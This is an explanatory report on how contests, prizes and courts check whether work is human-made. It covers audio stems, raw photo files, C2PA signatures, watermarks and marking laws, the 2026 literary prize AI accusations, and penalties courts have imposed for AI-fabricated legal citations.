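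A gatekeeper can learn more from the recording's separate tracks, known as stems, for example by listening to or scanning the lead vocal without the band. Stems are not conclusive either, since software can split a finished AI song into vocal, bass and drum tracks. A working singer usually leaves more evidence, such as several takes of the same verse, false starts, breaths and the sound of the room. Interspace Music advises musicians to keep stems, dated project files, takes and performer credits in case they have to contest an exclusion. Most of this material is free to save during recording, but musicians can't honestly recreate it later.

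### Pictures and raw files

People are not much better at judging pictures. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 on an online quiz in which about 12,500 people judged whether images were real or AI-generated. Of some 287,000 judgements, 62% were correct. People did best on portraits and worse on landscapes. Contest judges have erred in both directions. Boris Eldagsen won a category of the Sony World Photography Awards in 2023 with an AI-generated picture, then refused the prize. In 2024, Miles Astray won prizes in the AI category of another contest with a real photograph of a flamingo.

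Like audio detectors, image detectors look for patterns left by the generator's decoder. They may also look for the absence of the noise that a camera's sensor adds to every picture. They share the audio detectors' weakness, because a website that shrinks or recompresses a picture can blur both the patterns and the noise. The original file is better evidence for a contest. World Press Photo, a photojournalism contest, asks entrants who reach the later rounds for the files recorded by their cameras.

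A raw file stores the sensor's readings before software turns them into a finished picture. Each point on a typical sensor measures only red, green or blue light, and software later fills in the other two colours. A judge converts the raw file into a picture and compares it side by side with the entry on several points.

- The objects should match. A lamp post that appears in only one of the two pictures shows that somebody removed or added it.
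- The entry may be cropped, but what remains should line up with the raw file.
- Changes of brightness and colour should stay within the contest's rules.
- The recorded time, lens and exposure should fit the scene and the photographer's account.
- Frames taken just before and after should show the same scene from slightly different moments.

An AI-generated picture normally has no raw file, and faking a convincing sequence of raw files takes skill. But someone can convert a generated picture into a raw format, or photograph a good print of it with a real camera. Comparing an entry with its raw file therefore gives strong evidence that the photographer didn't alter the scene after taking the picture, but weaker evidence that the scene was in front of the camera. An honest entrant may also have no raw file to show, since many phones and press cameras save only compressed files.

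### Signed metadata

Some cameras now attach a signed record to each picture so that viewers can check where it came from. The common standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC.

1. The camera takes a picture and calculates a hash from the image data. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one pixel.
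2. The camera lists some facts, such as the time and the fact that it created the picture, and binds them to the hash in a statement called a claim.
3. It signs the claim with a secret key. A certificate, issued by an organisation that viewers trust, links the key to the manufacturer.
4. The camera stores the facts, the claim and the signature in the image file as a manifest.
5. If someone edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a second manifest. This lists the changes, such as cropping or filling an area with AI, refers back to the first manifest and carries the program's own signature.
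6. A viewer's software recalculates the hash, verifies the signatures and checks that nobody has revoked the certificates.

The same system can identify AI images, because a generator can sign a manifest stating that it made the picture.

A program that ignores the standard may change the pixels but leave the old manifest in place, so the hash no longer matches and the check fails. More often, the manifest is lost. Many social networks recompress uploaded pictures and discard the metadata, and screenshots don't copy the original's metadata. The result looks like the billions of pictures taken with cameras that don't sign their files. A valid manifest therefore supports a claim about a picture's origin, but a missing one proves nothing. Contest organizers who want to use manifests should collect the original file through their own entry form rather than download it from a photographer's social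 media page.

The signature also proves less than people may think. It shows that the record was signed with a key assigned to a certain make of camera or program, but usually not who held the camera or what was in front of the lens. If someone photographs an AI image on a screen with a signing camera, the photograph will have a valid record.

The camera itself can also fail, as Nikon's Z6III did in 2025. Shortly after Nikon added C2PA signing to the camera, the photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw in the mode that combines several exposures. Users could load an image the camera had not taken, blend it into a new exposure and receive a valid signature for the result. Horshack demonstrated this with an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had issued. That was the right response, but it also took away the proof from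 photographers who had done nothing wrong, because a checker can't tell their signed pictures from forged ones by the signature. Contests still have reason to ask for raw files, because relying on signatures alone would expose them to the next such flaw.

### Watermarks

The watermark that a model's maker hides in its output is part of the picture or sound itself, unlike a manifest. Google's system, SynthID, makes tiny changes to pixels or the audio signal while Google's models generate content. Such a mark can often survive compression, cropping or a screenshot, any of which may destroy metadata. Google builds it into music from Lyria, the generator whose output Bordovský's detector misclassified as human-made, so using both methods can catch music that one alone would miss.

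A watermark is strong evidence that a particular company's model produced or altered the file, but it doesn't show how much the model did. A photographer who uses an AI tool to fill in one corner of a real picture may end up with a watermarked file, which breaks a total ban but perhaps not a rule that allows minor retouching. Finding no watermark means only that the checker's tool didn't detect one. The image may come from another company's model, from a free model that somebody runs at home with the watermark switched off, or from a camera. Determined cheats can also degrade a watermark, though this somewhat reduces the image's quality.

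### Marking laws

Manifests and watermarks help gatekeepers only if generators use them, and legislators have begun to require this.

| Place | Main duty | Date |
|---|---|---|
| China | Visible labels on AI content that might mislead people, plus a hidden label in the metadata | In force since 1 September 2025 |
| EU | AI providers must mark output so that machines can recognise it | The AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the start |
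| California | Large AI providers must embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio and offer a free tool to check for it | Postponed from 1 January to 2 August 2026 |

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving AI systems already on the market more time to comply with the EU's marking duty. A gatekeeper therefore can't assume that every AI-generated picture made in Europe since August 2026 carries a mark. The duty also exempts AI that only assists with standard editing, a use that many contests allow anyway.

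China's rules go furthest in making platforms look for the marks. Platforms must check the metadata of what users post and label a post as AI-generated if they find the hidden label, as possibly AI-generated if only the user declares it, and as suspected if they find other signs. The rules also forbid maliciously removing the labels. A contest could copy the three categories so that readers know what kind of evidence a label is based on.

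The free checking tools that California requires are probably the most useful part of these laws for a small contest, whose organisers can run a winning picture through several of them in a few minutes. But the law covers only providers with more than a million monthly users, and it doesn't cover text. From 2027, large online platforms must also stop removing provenance data that meets recognised standards, which would make manifests more useful to gatekeepers that receive work through social media. From 2028, makers of new cameras and other recording devices must offer buyers the option of embedding this data.

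None of these laws requires artists to prove that their work is human-made. They make it easier to catch an entrant who used a popular generator and submitted the file unaltered. Someone who runs an open model at home or knows how to remove a mark can still submit an unmarked file that looks like an honest entrant's.

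## Investigating an accusation

Organizers of a photography contest can check a suspect picture against its raw file. Literary prize organizers have no equally good evidence for a short story, so they have to work out how it was written from drafts, messages and interviews. Several prizes faced this problem in 2026, after outsiders ran winning works through AI detectors and published the results. The Caine Prize gave the fullest account of its inquiry.

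### The Caine Prize review

The Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza won the Caine Prize on 6 October for his story "The Blue Fighter". Five days later, according to CNN's *An impossible argument to win* (2026), The Atlantic published an article about the story by Vauhini Vara. Its headline said that yet another prizewinner seemed to be AI. *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, Associated Press, 2026) reports that Pangram had flagged the entire story except for an excerpt from another author's poem.

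The BBC's *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story* (2026) reports an interview in which Vara gave other reasons. She had run the prize's earlier winners and Kundizeza's 2021 story through Pangram, which rated them all 100% human. The 2021 story was so different in tone that it seemed to her to be by another person. She had also noticed that the winning story had many metaphors and sentences that set up a contrast, such as one beginning "Not with anger, but with the quiet resignation". allAfrica's *It's My Work, I Stand By It* (2026) reports that she called the story "bad" and "maudlin" in the article, but those are criticisms of its quality, not evidence of who wrote it.

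The prize did not check entries for AI and relied on writers to vouch that their work was original. Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the prize's trustees, told the BBC that she heard of the allegation on a Friday and that the article came out that Sunday. The prize opened a review the same day. Two days later, Kundizeza denied the allegation on X. He said he had a documented history of the story's development, and that a writer's style can change a great deal in five years.

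Susi Owusu, the Caine Prize's interim director, led the month-long review, and the prize published a summary on 11 November. The reviewers interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and The Shallow Tales Review, the magazine that first published the story in 2025. An independent digital forensics investigator analysed the metadata of the drafts. Before the final submission, Kundizeza had created four Word documents, which represented up to 27 hours of writing and editing. He started in April 2025 and finished in June, after a lot of communication with Vangile Gantsho, the South African poet who had inspired the story. He had heard her read a poem about her father's obsession with building fish tanks.

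The trustees found no evidence that AI had produced the story, let the award stand and declared the matter closed. They did not mention running a detector themselves, and said that detectors alone cannot reliably determine authorship.

News reports differ on how much prize money was at stake. Mutsaka put the prize at $10,000, while NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) put it at $13,000. When the Caine Prize announced its judges, it promised the winner £10,000, or about $13,000, so the lower figure is probably the amount in pounds mislabeled as dollars.

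The review is good evidence that Kundizeza worked on the story for weeks, but weaker evidence about who wrote each sentence. The trustees did not publish the drafts, name the investigator, or explain why Pangram flagged nearly the whole text. They also had an interest in the result, since withdrawing the award would have damaged the prize's reputation. But they had seen the drafts and questioned the writer, which nobody at The Atlantic claims to have done.

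The magazine stood by its article. It told NPR that it was in the public interest to raise the possibility that the detector was right, because one of the most accurate detectors had rated a winning story almost 100% AI and all 25 previous winners 100% human. Those 25 results are weaker evidence than they may seem, since a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of such stories would still have a 28% chance of flagging none of them. The larger tests of Pangram are better evidence that its errors are rare, and they make the flag a good reason to investigate. But the allegation against Kundizeza remains unproven, and the only people who have examined his drafts rejected it.

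### The other prizes

| Prize | Work questioned | What the organisers did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Short Story Prize | "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir | Reviewed the winning stories | Found the allegations unfounded |
| Prix Goncourt | A first novel by Thélyson Orélien | Investigated | Dropped the novel from the longlist |
| Caine Prize | "The Blue Fighter" by Simbarashe Kundizeza | Examined drafts and held interviews | Upheld the award |
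| CBC Short Story Prize | "A Season of Crows" by Larah Luna | Said they trusted their existing process | No review announced by 7 December |
| CBC Poetry Prize | "The Hydrangea" by Adam Keith Johnston | Said they trusted their existing process | No review announced by 7 December |

In June, the Commonwealth Foundation's director-general announced a review of all the winning stories, not only Nazir's, and of how the prize deals with AI (Farook, 2026, *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*). Reviewing every winner takes longer, but it keeps the accused writer from being the only one under suspicion, and it can uncover a problem that the accuser missed. NPR reports that the review, like the Caine Prize's, took a "human-centered" approach.

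The Goncourt, France's most prestigious literary award, reached the opposite result in September, removing a first novel by the Haitian-Canadian writer Orélien from its longlist. Orélien also denies using AI. The removal is a setback for a first-time novelist, but it does not prove that the accusation was true.

David Gaertner's essay *Defending the Human* (Trace & Address, 2026) describes how the winners of two prizes run by the CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, came under suspicion of using AI. The suspicion arose on 27 November, a day after Johnston won the poetry prize. The Discordia Review, an independent newsletter, ran both winning works through Pangram and reported that they were 100% AI-generated, although it called its own evidence "circumstantial". On 1 December Originality.ai published scores of 97% for Luna's story and 88% for Johnston's poem, and also warned that they were not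 proof. Johnston denies using AI and has offered to cooperate with any review. Luna, who won in May, had not responded publicly when the essay appeared.

Originality.ai's score adds little to the case against the story, because the company's detector wrongly flagged about one in ten passages of fiction in Epoch AI's test. The company also sells detection, so it gains from the publicity. A poem gives any detector less text to analyze.

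The CBC replied that it trusts the waivers entrants sign and its three levels of judging. Neither answers the accusation, because the accusers say the writers' waivers are false, and judges who weren't looking for AI can't rule it out afterwards. The CBC's silence about a review leaves the writers worse off than an inquiry might, because Johnston has offered evidence and nobody has agreed to look at it.

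### What drafts can prove

Drafts are usually the best evidence a writer can offer, especially if they were saved before anyone raised a suspicion. A Word file records when it was created, when it was last saved and roughly how long it was open. An online editor such as Google Docs also keeps earlier versions, so an investigator can see how the text developed. The drafts of a story written from scratch normally include abandoned openings, scenes that moved and sentences that changed several times.

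These records can make a chatbot user look innocent or an honest writer look guilty. Word's timer can keep running while the writer is away from the keyboard, so if the Caine Prize's 27 hours came from that timer, they are an upper limit on the time spent writing. A writer who pastes each new draft into a clean file resets the timer, and may seem to have finished a story in ten minutes. Someone who retypes a chatbot's story leaves a record of steady typing from beginning to end, and so does an honest writer who types up a longhand draft.

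A draft's date is weaker evidence of human authorship than it used to be. A draft from 2021 would nearly clear its author, because no chatbot could write a convincing story then. Kundizeza's drafts date from 2025, when anyone could have used a chatbot, so they help him only to the extent that they show him composing the text.

The harder drafts are to fake, the more they should count against a detector's flag. Suppose organisers see a 5% chance that a story breaks the rule. A flag from a detector that catches 90% of AI-written stories and wrongly flags 0.1% of human ones raises that chance to about 98%. To bring it back below 50%, the organisers would need drafts that are more than 47 times as likely to come from an honest writer as from a cheat. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of human stories, the flag raises the chance only to 83%, and drafts that are five times as likely to come from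 an honest writer are enough. A few files with the right dates might meet this lower standard, but to meet the higher one a writer would probably need drafts in which individual sentences change over time, along with copies that an editor or friend received before the accusation.

Investigators should also look for AI use late in the writing process. Southard (2026), in *This is supposed to be hard*, warns that editing is a trap for writers who use AI. If a writer finished a story alone and then had a chatbot polish it, most of the sentences would change from one draft to the next while the plot stayed the same. With the writer's permission, investigators could run a detector on each draft to see which one is flagged first. This would be consistent with the Caine trustees' view that detectors are unreliable on their own, and it might have explained the conflict between Pangram's result and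 the metadata.

### Other evidence of authorship

| Evidence | What it supports | How it can mislead | Who may be at a disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and messages | The writer had the idea | The writer may have given the idea to a chatbot | People who plan in their heads and show nobody their work |
| Earlier work | The writer can write like this | Styles change, and a model can imitate an old one | Newcomers, and people who switch genre or language |
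| An interview about the text | The writer knows it well | Cheats can study it, and honest writers forget | Nervous people, and those speaking a second language |
| The first editor's account | What the text looked like when it arrived | The editor may want to protect the magazine | Writers whose work has had no editor |

Kundizeza had unusually good evidence of where his story came from. He could name the poem, the poet and the event in Ghana where he heard it. He told the BBC that his own father, an accountant, had quit his job to grow tomatoes. This makes it likely that the story was his idea, but it is weaker evidence that he wrote the words, because someone can give a chatbot family memories and have it write the story. Messages with a poet are stronger evidence if they include passages in progress, and the writer can't alter the recipient's copy.

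An interview should therefore focus more on the text than on what inspired it. The interviewer can ask which scene the writer found hardest, what an earlier ending looked like, or why the story leaves a character's motive unclear, and then check the answers against the drafts. One wrong answer proves little, since few people remember every decision in a story they finished a year ago, but several are more serious. Organisers should let writers see the general topics in advance and answer in their strongest language, because the interview is meant to test authorship, not spoken English.

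Vara's comparison with the 2021 story supports the accusation by making it less likely that Pangram mistakes Kundizeza's usual style for AI. But if he deliberately wrote "The Blue Fighter" in another style, as he says writers often do, the earlier story can't show how the detector treats that style. Both CBC winners were newcomers with no earlier publications to compare.

Even an honest writer with good answers may be hurt by having to give them. Johnston told his accusers that the poem grew out of his mother's death and what he wrote about it. Gaertner objects that Johnston has had to offer his grief as evidence and discuss the loss in public. Organisers can avoid some of this by hearing personal evidence in private.

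### Who gets accused

Many people see racism in the choice of targets. NPR reports that all the authors accused in the prize scandals it covered were nonwhite, and Wakatama told NPR that anyone who denies the bias is lying. *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (Mutsaka, 2026) quotes the Radical Books Collective, which organises book clubs and literary events, calling the accusations "digital lynchings" of Black authors. *People Love AI. Unless They Think a Black Writer Used It* (Courquet-Lesaulnier, 2026) adds that publishers use AI for marketing copy, rejection letters and editing while treating a writer's suspected use as a scandal.

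The claim that detectors misread African or non-native English has the weakest support, at least for Pangram. Kejera calls detectors biased against speakers of "non-standard" English, but the best-known study behind this claim predates Pangram. Pangram flagged none of the 25 earlier winners of the Caine Prize, a small but relevant test because the prize goes to African writers. The BBC also reports that in the June test on academic papers, Pangram and two other detectors made no mistakes on human writing by non-native speakers. The researchers still recommended using such tools only to flag work for further investigation.

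Defenders of detectors reply that the software flagged the works because of their text, regardless of who wrote them. Tipismana Urbano's *The Part About the Machines* (2026) discusses an award-winning Peruvian novel that, according to the newspaper El País, Pangram rated 99% AI. She compares denying that most AI text is now detectable to denying that aeroplanes or vaccines exist, in a passage that Owen (2026) quotes in *For now we do live in a world where it is possible*. She is right that most AI text is detectable, but the false positive rate is what matters to an accused writer.

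The reply also leaves out the choice of whose work to scan. Suppose a detector has the same error rates for every group, but accusers scan one group's stories ten times as often as another's. The first group will receive ten times as many false accusations, and more of its rule-breakers will get caught. A journalist may choose a story because it won a prize, because someone sent a tip, or because a writer from Harare seemed an unlikely winner, and the detector's score will be the same whatever the reason.

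Accusers can partly answer this by publishing the results for everything they scanned, including the works that passed. Vara did some of that by reporting the results for earlier Caine winners. The scan of Commonwealth winners since 2012 went further because it covered every region, including Canada and Europe. But neither shows how prizes with mostly white winners would fare. Someone could find out by choosing a range of prizes in advance, scanning all their recent winners and publishing the totals, without naming anyone until after an inquiry.

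Organisers' decisions can also be unequal. Alongside *Caine Prize Confirms Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza as 2026 Winner* (2026), the African literary site Brittle Paper carried the news that Philippe Jaenada had admitted, a day after receiving the Goncourt, that he had used AI. The headline mentioned questions about double standards, since the Goncourt had dropped Orélien over AI use that he denies. Whether the two decisions were inconsistent depends on what Jaenada used AI for.

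### What an accusation costs

Kundizeza told NPR that he first thought the article was a misunderstanding he could easily clear up. Then he began to fear that it could end his career, because its tone was so damning. He called the trustees' decision a huge relief and a "small measure of vindication", but said that some people still trust the Pangram score. He added that anyone who argues against such a score comes across as opposed to technology.

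Research suggests that readers who believe an accusation of AI use will like the story less. Trace & Address reports that Raj, Berg and Seamans ran sixteen experiments with more than 27,000 readers, who rated the same poems and stories lower when told that a machine had written them. They mainly found the work less authentic, and Berg calls the effect "sticky". The experiments did not test what happens when a prize later clears the author. Still, they give organisers a reason to investigate before a suspicion becomes public, because readers may still think less of the story after a correction.

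An accusation can harm people who weren't accused. Granta, a British literary magazine, had published the Commonwealth prize's regional winners every year since 2012, but Kejera reports that this arrangement ended after the accusation against Nazir. Future winners will lose Granta's readers whether or not Nazir did anything wrong.

Less prominent writers may not get an inquiry at all. The ghostwriter Sally McGraw told NPR that a prospective client emailed her to say several detectors had flagged her writing sample. McGraw says she wrote the sample herself and believes she lost the job because of the result. The client says she chose someone else for experience and fit. McGraw let the matter drop because the job was small, so nobody examined her drafts. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, warned in May that an author can lose a publishing contract and their reputation over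 a false positive.

### Running a fair inquiry

Anyone should be able to raise a concern, but a detector score alone should not open a full inquiry. The accuser should name the detector and its version, supply the exact text scanned, list any other works scanned at the same time and point to the passages that seem suspicious. An accuser who sells detectors or competes for the same prize should disclose that interest. The Caine Prize plans to give judges guidance in 2027 on raising concerns, which should help them speak up before the award is made.

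The writer should learn of the accusation before the public does and have enough time to answer it. The Caine Prize had about two days before the article appeared, which is too short for anyone to find year-old files, interview an editor and hire an investigator. The prize needed a month. Journalists don't have to wait for a prize's inquiry, but they can give the writer a week or two and describe the drafts if the writer offers them. Organisers should ask the writer to preserve old files and send copies without resaving the originals, because saving a file changes its date.

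Organisers can do less harm by examining the evidence before they announce a winner. The Caine Prize, for example, shortlists five stories. If its organisers asked all five writers for drafts and a short interview, they would single out nobody as a suspect and could settle doubts in private. The call for entries should mention this requirement so that writers know to keep their drafts, and organisers should accept other evidence from those who have none.

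The burden of proof matters most when there are no more records to check. The CBC can disqualify a writer who fails to provide "adequate proof" of eligibility, but Gaertner points out that its rules don't specify what would prove human authorship, who may ask for proof or when. Read strictly, the rules would let the CBC disqualify an honest poet who deleted every draft. The Caine trustees instead looked for evidence of AI use and upheld the award when they found none. Under that approach, the same poet would keep the prize, but a writer who carefully hid their use of AI might keep it too.

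A reasonable compromise is to require the writer to cooperate and the organisers to prove their case. The writer hands over any drafts that exist and answers questions, and the organisers may draw conclusions from a refusal or a false answer. They should not draw conclusions from a lack of drafts unless the rules told entrants to keep them. The people deciding the case also need to agree beforehand on which uses of AI would break the rule. Otherwise, a writer who admits to using AI to look up a synonym could be found guilty for that alone.

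When the accusation is public, the result should be too. The Caine Prize published enough to show which kinds of evidence it had examined, but a short account of how the drafts changed would have been more persuasive than a total of 27 hours. It could have given that account without printing the drafts. If the accusation never became public, organisers should tell only the writer and the person who complained, because announcing that a writer is innocent reveals that they were under suspicion.

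The writer should receive the evidence and the reasons for the decision in time to appeal, and people who took no part in the decision should hear the appeal. A small prize without such people could arrange with another prize to hear each other's appeals. The accuser should be able to reopen the case with new evidence, such as a chatbot remark left in an early draft, but not with a score from another detector. The Caine Prize has promised to publish a process for reviewing future concerns.

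### Consent before a scan

The Caine Prize now requires writers to agree before anyone scans their story, probably because of its experience in October. Wakatama told the BBC that she was not against using AI to check entries, but objected to making it the "final arbiter". She also did not want writers, especially Black writers, to be the testing ground for a technology she considered "rough and ready". Kejera notes that the Commonwealth winners' stories were scanned without their express permission.

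Requiring organisers to get a writer's consent before using a detector prevents secret scans, which is useful even to people who trust detectors. The writer learns of the suspicion early and can offer drafts when answering the request. The writer can also find out which company will receive the work and whether it will keep a copy.

But the consent requirement applies only to the prize's organisers. The entries are already in print and any reader can scan them with an AI detector, so the organisers may first learn of a high score from a newspaper. They could avoid this by asking every shortlisted writer on the same day for consent to scan their entry, before choosing a winner.

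The organisers would also have to decide how to treat a refusal. Consent is hardly voluntary if refusing counts against the writer, but a cheat will refuse if there are no consequences. Honest writers may also refuse, on principle or because they fear being wrongly flagged. The organisers can still ask them for drafts and an interview, which they would need before acting on a flag anyway.

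## Choosing a penalty

Prizes and conferences rarely explain in detail how they chose a penalty. Courts publish their reasons, so their rulings on fake citations are the fullest record other gatekeepers can learn from.

The first of these cases to become widely known was *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided in June 2023. Two lawyers bringing an injury claim against an airline had used ChatGPT for research, and their brief cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the two stood by them and filed supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined them and their firm a total of $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every real judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database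 of such rulings, that Castel punished the lawyers' decision to "double down" as well as the original mistake.

### What the courts punish

Most courts punish lawyers for filing false material and for misleading the judge about it, not for using AI. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, explains the reasoning at length in its order in *LNU v. Blanche* (2026).

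Mike Sethi and William Rounds represented a family seeking asylum. Law graduates without a licence wrote their firm's briefs, and the two lawyers did not normally check the citations. The opening brief cited two cases that did not exist and attributed quotations to two real cases that did not contain them. The government's lawyers did not point this out. Rounds noticed the fake cases while preparing for the hearing, and Sethi then told the court they were typographical errors. He offered two real cases with similar names as replacements, but these did not support the argument. At the hearing, Rounds denied three times that anyone had used AI before he conceded it was possible.

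The judges wrote that lawyers break the rules "at the point of signing and filing", however they prepared the brief. A lawyer who makes up a case without AI commits the same offence. The court therefore only has to establish whether a cited case exists and supports the argument, and can skip the hardest part of enforcing a ban, which is proving that someone used AI. AI use mattered in *LNU* only because the lawyers had denied it.

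The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered but did not adopt a rule requiring lawyers and people representing themselves to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a person had checked its output. Chief Judge Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, recounts that many of the 13 public comments called the rule unnecessary because lawyers already had to file accurate information. The court posted a reminder instead. Canada's Federal Court, by contrast, required people to declare AI-generated content.

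The other side or the judge usually discovers a fake case by looking it up and finding nothing, or finding a different case under that reference. A false quotation from a real case takes longer to catch, because somebody has to read the case. In *Fletcher*, the judges listed 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements in one brief. The lawyer, Heather Hersh, blamed summaries on free legal websites, but the court searched those sites' summaries of the cited cases and found none of the false quotations.

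### Counting the cases

Charlotin's database had 1,455 decisions on 17 May 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had 2,334 by 23 November. More than 800 of the decisions involve lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), but most involve people representing themselves.

*Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) reports 11 American decisions in 2023 and 37 in 2024, followed by a steep rise.

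| US decisions | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 524 | 668 |
| People representing themselves | 308 | 405 |
| Lawyers | 208 | 256 |
| Decisions with a monetary sanction | 97 | 58 |
| Referrals to a disciplinary body | 59 | 21 |

The share of decisions with a monetary sanction fell from 19% in 2025 to 9% in the first seven months of 2026, and the share with a referral fell from 11% to 3%. Langham, however, describes a continuing crackdown, and the ABA Journal's *Sanctions ramping up in cases involving AI hallucinations* also suggests that monetary sanctions are becoming more common. A change in who was filing can't explain the fall, because people representing themselves made up about 60% of the cases in both years. Part of the fall is probably temporary, because courts normally ask for an explanation before they punish anyone, so in some of the 2026 cases they had not yet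 decided on a penalty by July.

The British barrister Matthew Lee had collected 100 entries by October 2026 in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), up from the two or three cases he knew of in February 2025. He attributes 64% of the entries to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers, and the rest are mixed or unclear. The list includes suspected and disputed cases, so it is not a count of proven AI use.

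Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. The database therefore leaves out fakes that nobody noticed and those that a judge noticed but did not write about. It covers the United States best because court records are easier to get there. Nobody can calculate an error rate from it, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered".

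### From a warning to losing the case

Courts can choose from a range of penalties and often combine several. These recent American examples run roughly from the mildest to the harshest.

1. Warning: a federal appeals court reminded a creditor's lawyer to "exercise care and diligence". One judge dissented and wanted a sanction, according to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*.
2. Costs: the Oregon Court of Appeals awarded $8,044 to a party that had to answer a brief with six fake citations, as Mealey's reports in *Oregon Panel Awards $8,044 In Attorney Fees For Responding To Fake Cites* (2026).
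3. Fine: the Fifth Circuit ordered Hersh to pay $2,500.
4. Removal from the case: a federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in a Massachusetts insurance dispute after three filings with false citations. The lawyer also had to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.
5. Referral to a regulator: a court referred a lawyer to the Alabama State Bar and recommended that it find the lawyer incompetent to practise. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* adds that the lawyer had to pay the other side more than $55,000.
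6. Loss of the case: the Oregon Supreme Court dismissed a petition whose supporting documents cited invented cases, as reported in OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026). The petitioners had been told that the court was considering sanctions. Less than 12 hours later they filed a sworn declaration citing at least four more cases that did not exist, according to the Oregon Supreme Court's *Witkins v. McGreevy*.

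Most of the sums are modest. In Langham's figures, the most common range was $1,000 to $5,000, which covered 37 of the 97 monetary sanctions in 2025 and 26 of the 58 in 2026. Only six exceeded $50,000 across both years.

One of the largest penalties came from *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery in which three briefs contained 15 fake cases and eight invented quotations. The judge fined the lead lawyer $15,500, using a formula the Oregon Court of Appeals had developed for fake citations, as NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) explains. That sum fits a rate of $500 for each fake case and $1,000 for each invented quotation. The judge later added $94,704 for the other side's fees and costs, according to Mealey's in *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026). About 86% of the $110,204 total therefore reflects how much the opponents'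 lawyers charged.

A fine can also be the smaller part of a penalty. Sethi and Rounds each paid $2,500, the same as Hersh, but the Ninth Circuit also suspended them from practising before it for six months. They had to send the order to their clients, opponents and judges in every pending case. For two years, everyone at their firm must state under penalty of perjury whether they used AI in a filing. A law firm that depends on immigration appeals will probably lose far more from the suspension and from sending out the order than from the fines.

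Regulators can also recover the cost of their own work. An Ontario lawyer who used fabricated citations had to pay the province's law society $31,150 in costs, which an expert called the highest such figure from any Canadian court or tribunal, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026). A year earlier, the lawyer in the Federal Court's *Hussein* case paid $100.

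### Owning up

Lawyers who admit the mistake promptly often get a lighter penalty. A firm in the same federal district as *Couvrette* included two fake citations in a brief, but it acknowledged them at once and took its own corrective steps, which satisfied the court, according to NWSidebar. In *Couvrette*, the lawyers offered to correct the record only if their opponents asked for sanctions. The lead lawyer also removed the fake cases and refiled the argument without explanation, which the judge called an attempted cover-up, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*. The judge then dismissed the claims permanently. Candour doesn't explain the whole difference, because the *Couvrette* lawyers had 23 false citations and quotations, compared with the firm's two.

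The Fifth Circuit wrote that Hersh would probably have received a lighter sanction if she had accepted responsibility, and the Ninth Circuit said much the same about Sethi and Rounds. The Fifth Circuit has also accepted that an admonition can be enough for a first offence if the lawyer meant no harm and has already apologised.

Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 recent American cases involving lawyers and found that serious consequences were much less common when lawyers promptly admitted the error, and more common when they shifted blame or gave misleading explanations. Nearly every error that mattered a great deal to the case led to a serious consequence. The comparison can't prove that admitting a mistake caused the lighter treatment, because lawyers who admitted mistakes quickly may also have made smaller ones. But it is consistent with the reasons judges give.

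In the Ninth Circuit, owning up means immediately telling the court and the opponent what was wrong and how it happened. Sethi fell short of this even after the court ordered him to explain himself. In another case, he filed a notice that listed two invented citations as "errors" and supplied real ones, without mentioning that the original cases did not exist.

A lighter penalty for confessing suits courts because a lawyer wrongly accused of citing a fake case can show that the case exists. It would be dangerous in a contest that relied on an AI detector, because a wrongly flagged writer would be punished less for falsely confessing than for honestly denying the charge.

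### Do penalties deter?

Some judges impose severe penalties to discourage others from the same conduct. An Alabama federal judge publicly reprimanded several lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. The judge also required them to show the order to their clients and colleagues. Artigliere and Hamilton report in *Reasonable or Overreach?* that the judge acknowledged going further than earlier courts and cited deterrence as a reason.

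Individual cases give reason to doubt that warnings and sanctions work. In a libel case against the businessman Mike Lindell, a judge wrote that earlier admonitions and sanctions had had "little, if any, remedial impact" (quoted in Reason's *AI in Court*). Hersh had also been warned in June 2025, when a judge in another case found that she had acted recklessly and suggested that a repeat would probably cost her money. She filed the brief with the invented quotations about three months later.

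The steep rise in cases might seem to settle the matter, but the number of decisions depends on several things at once:

decisions = *N* × *e* × *c*

Here *N* is the number of filings prepared with AI, *e* is the share of them that contain false material, and *c* is the share of those that somebody catches and a court writes about. Penalties are mainly supposed to lower *e*. Suppose *N* triples and *c* doubles. If lawyers were as careless as before, the number of decisions would rise sixfold. If it rose only fourfold, *e* would have fallen by a third, and the penalties might be working despite the increase.

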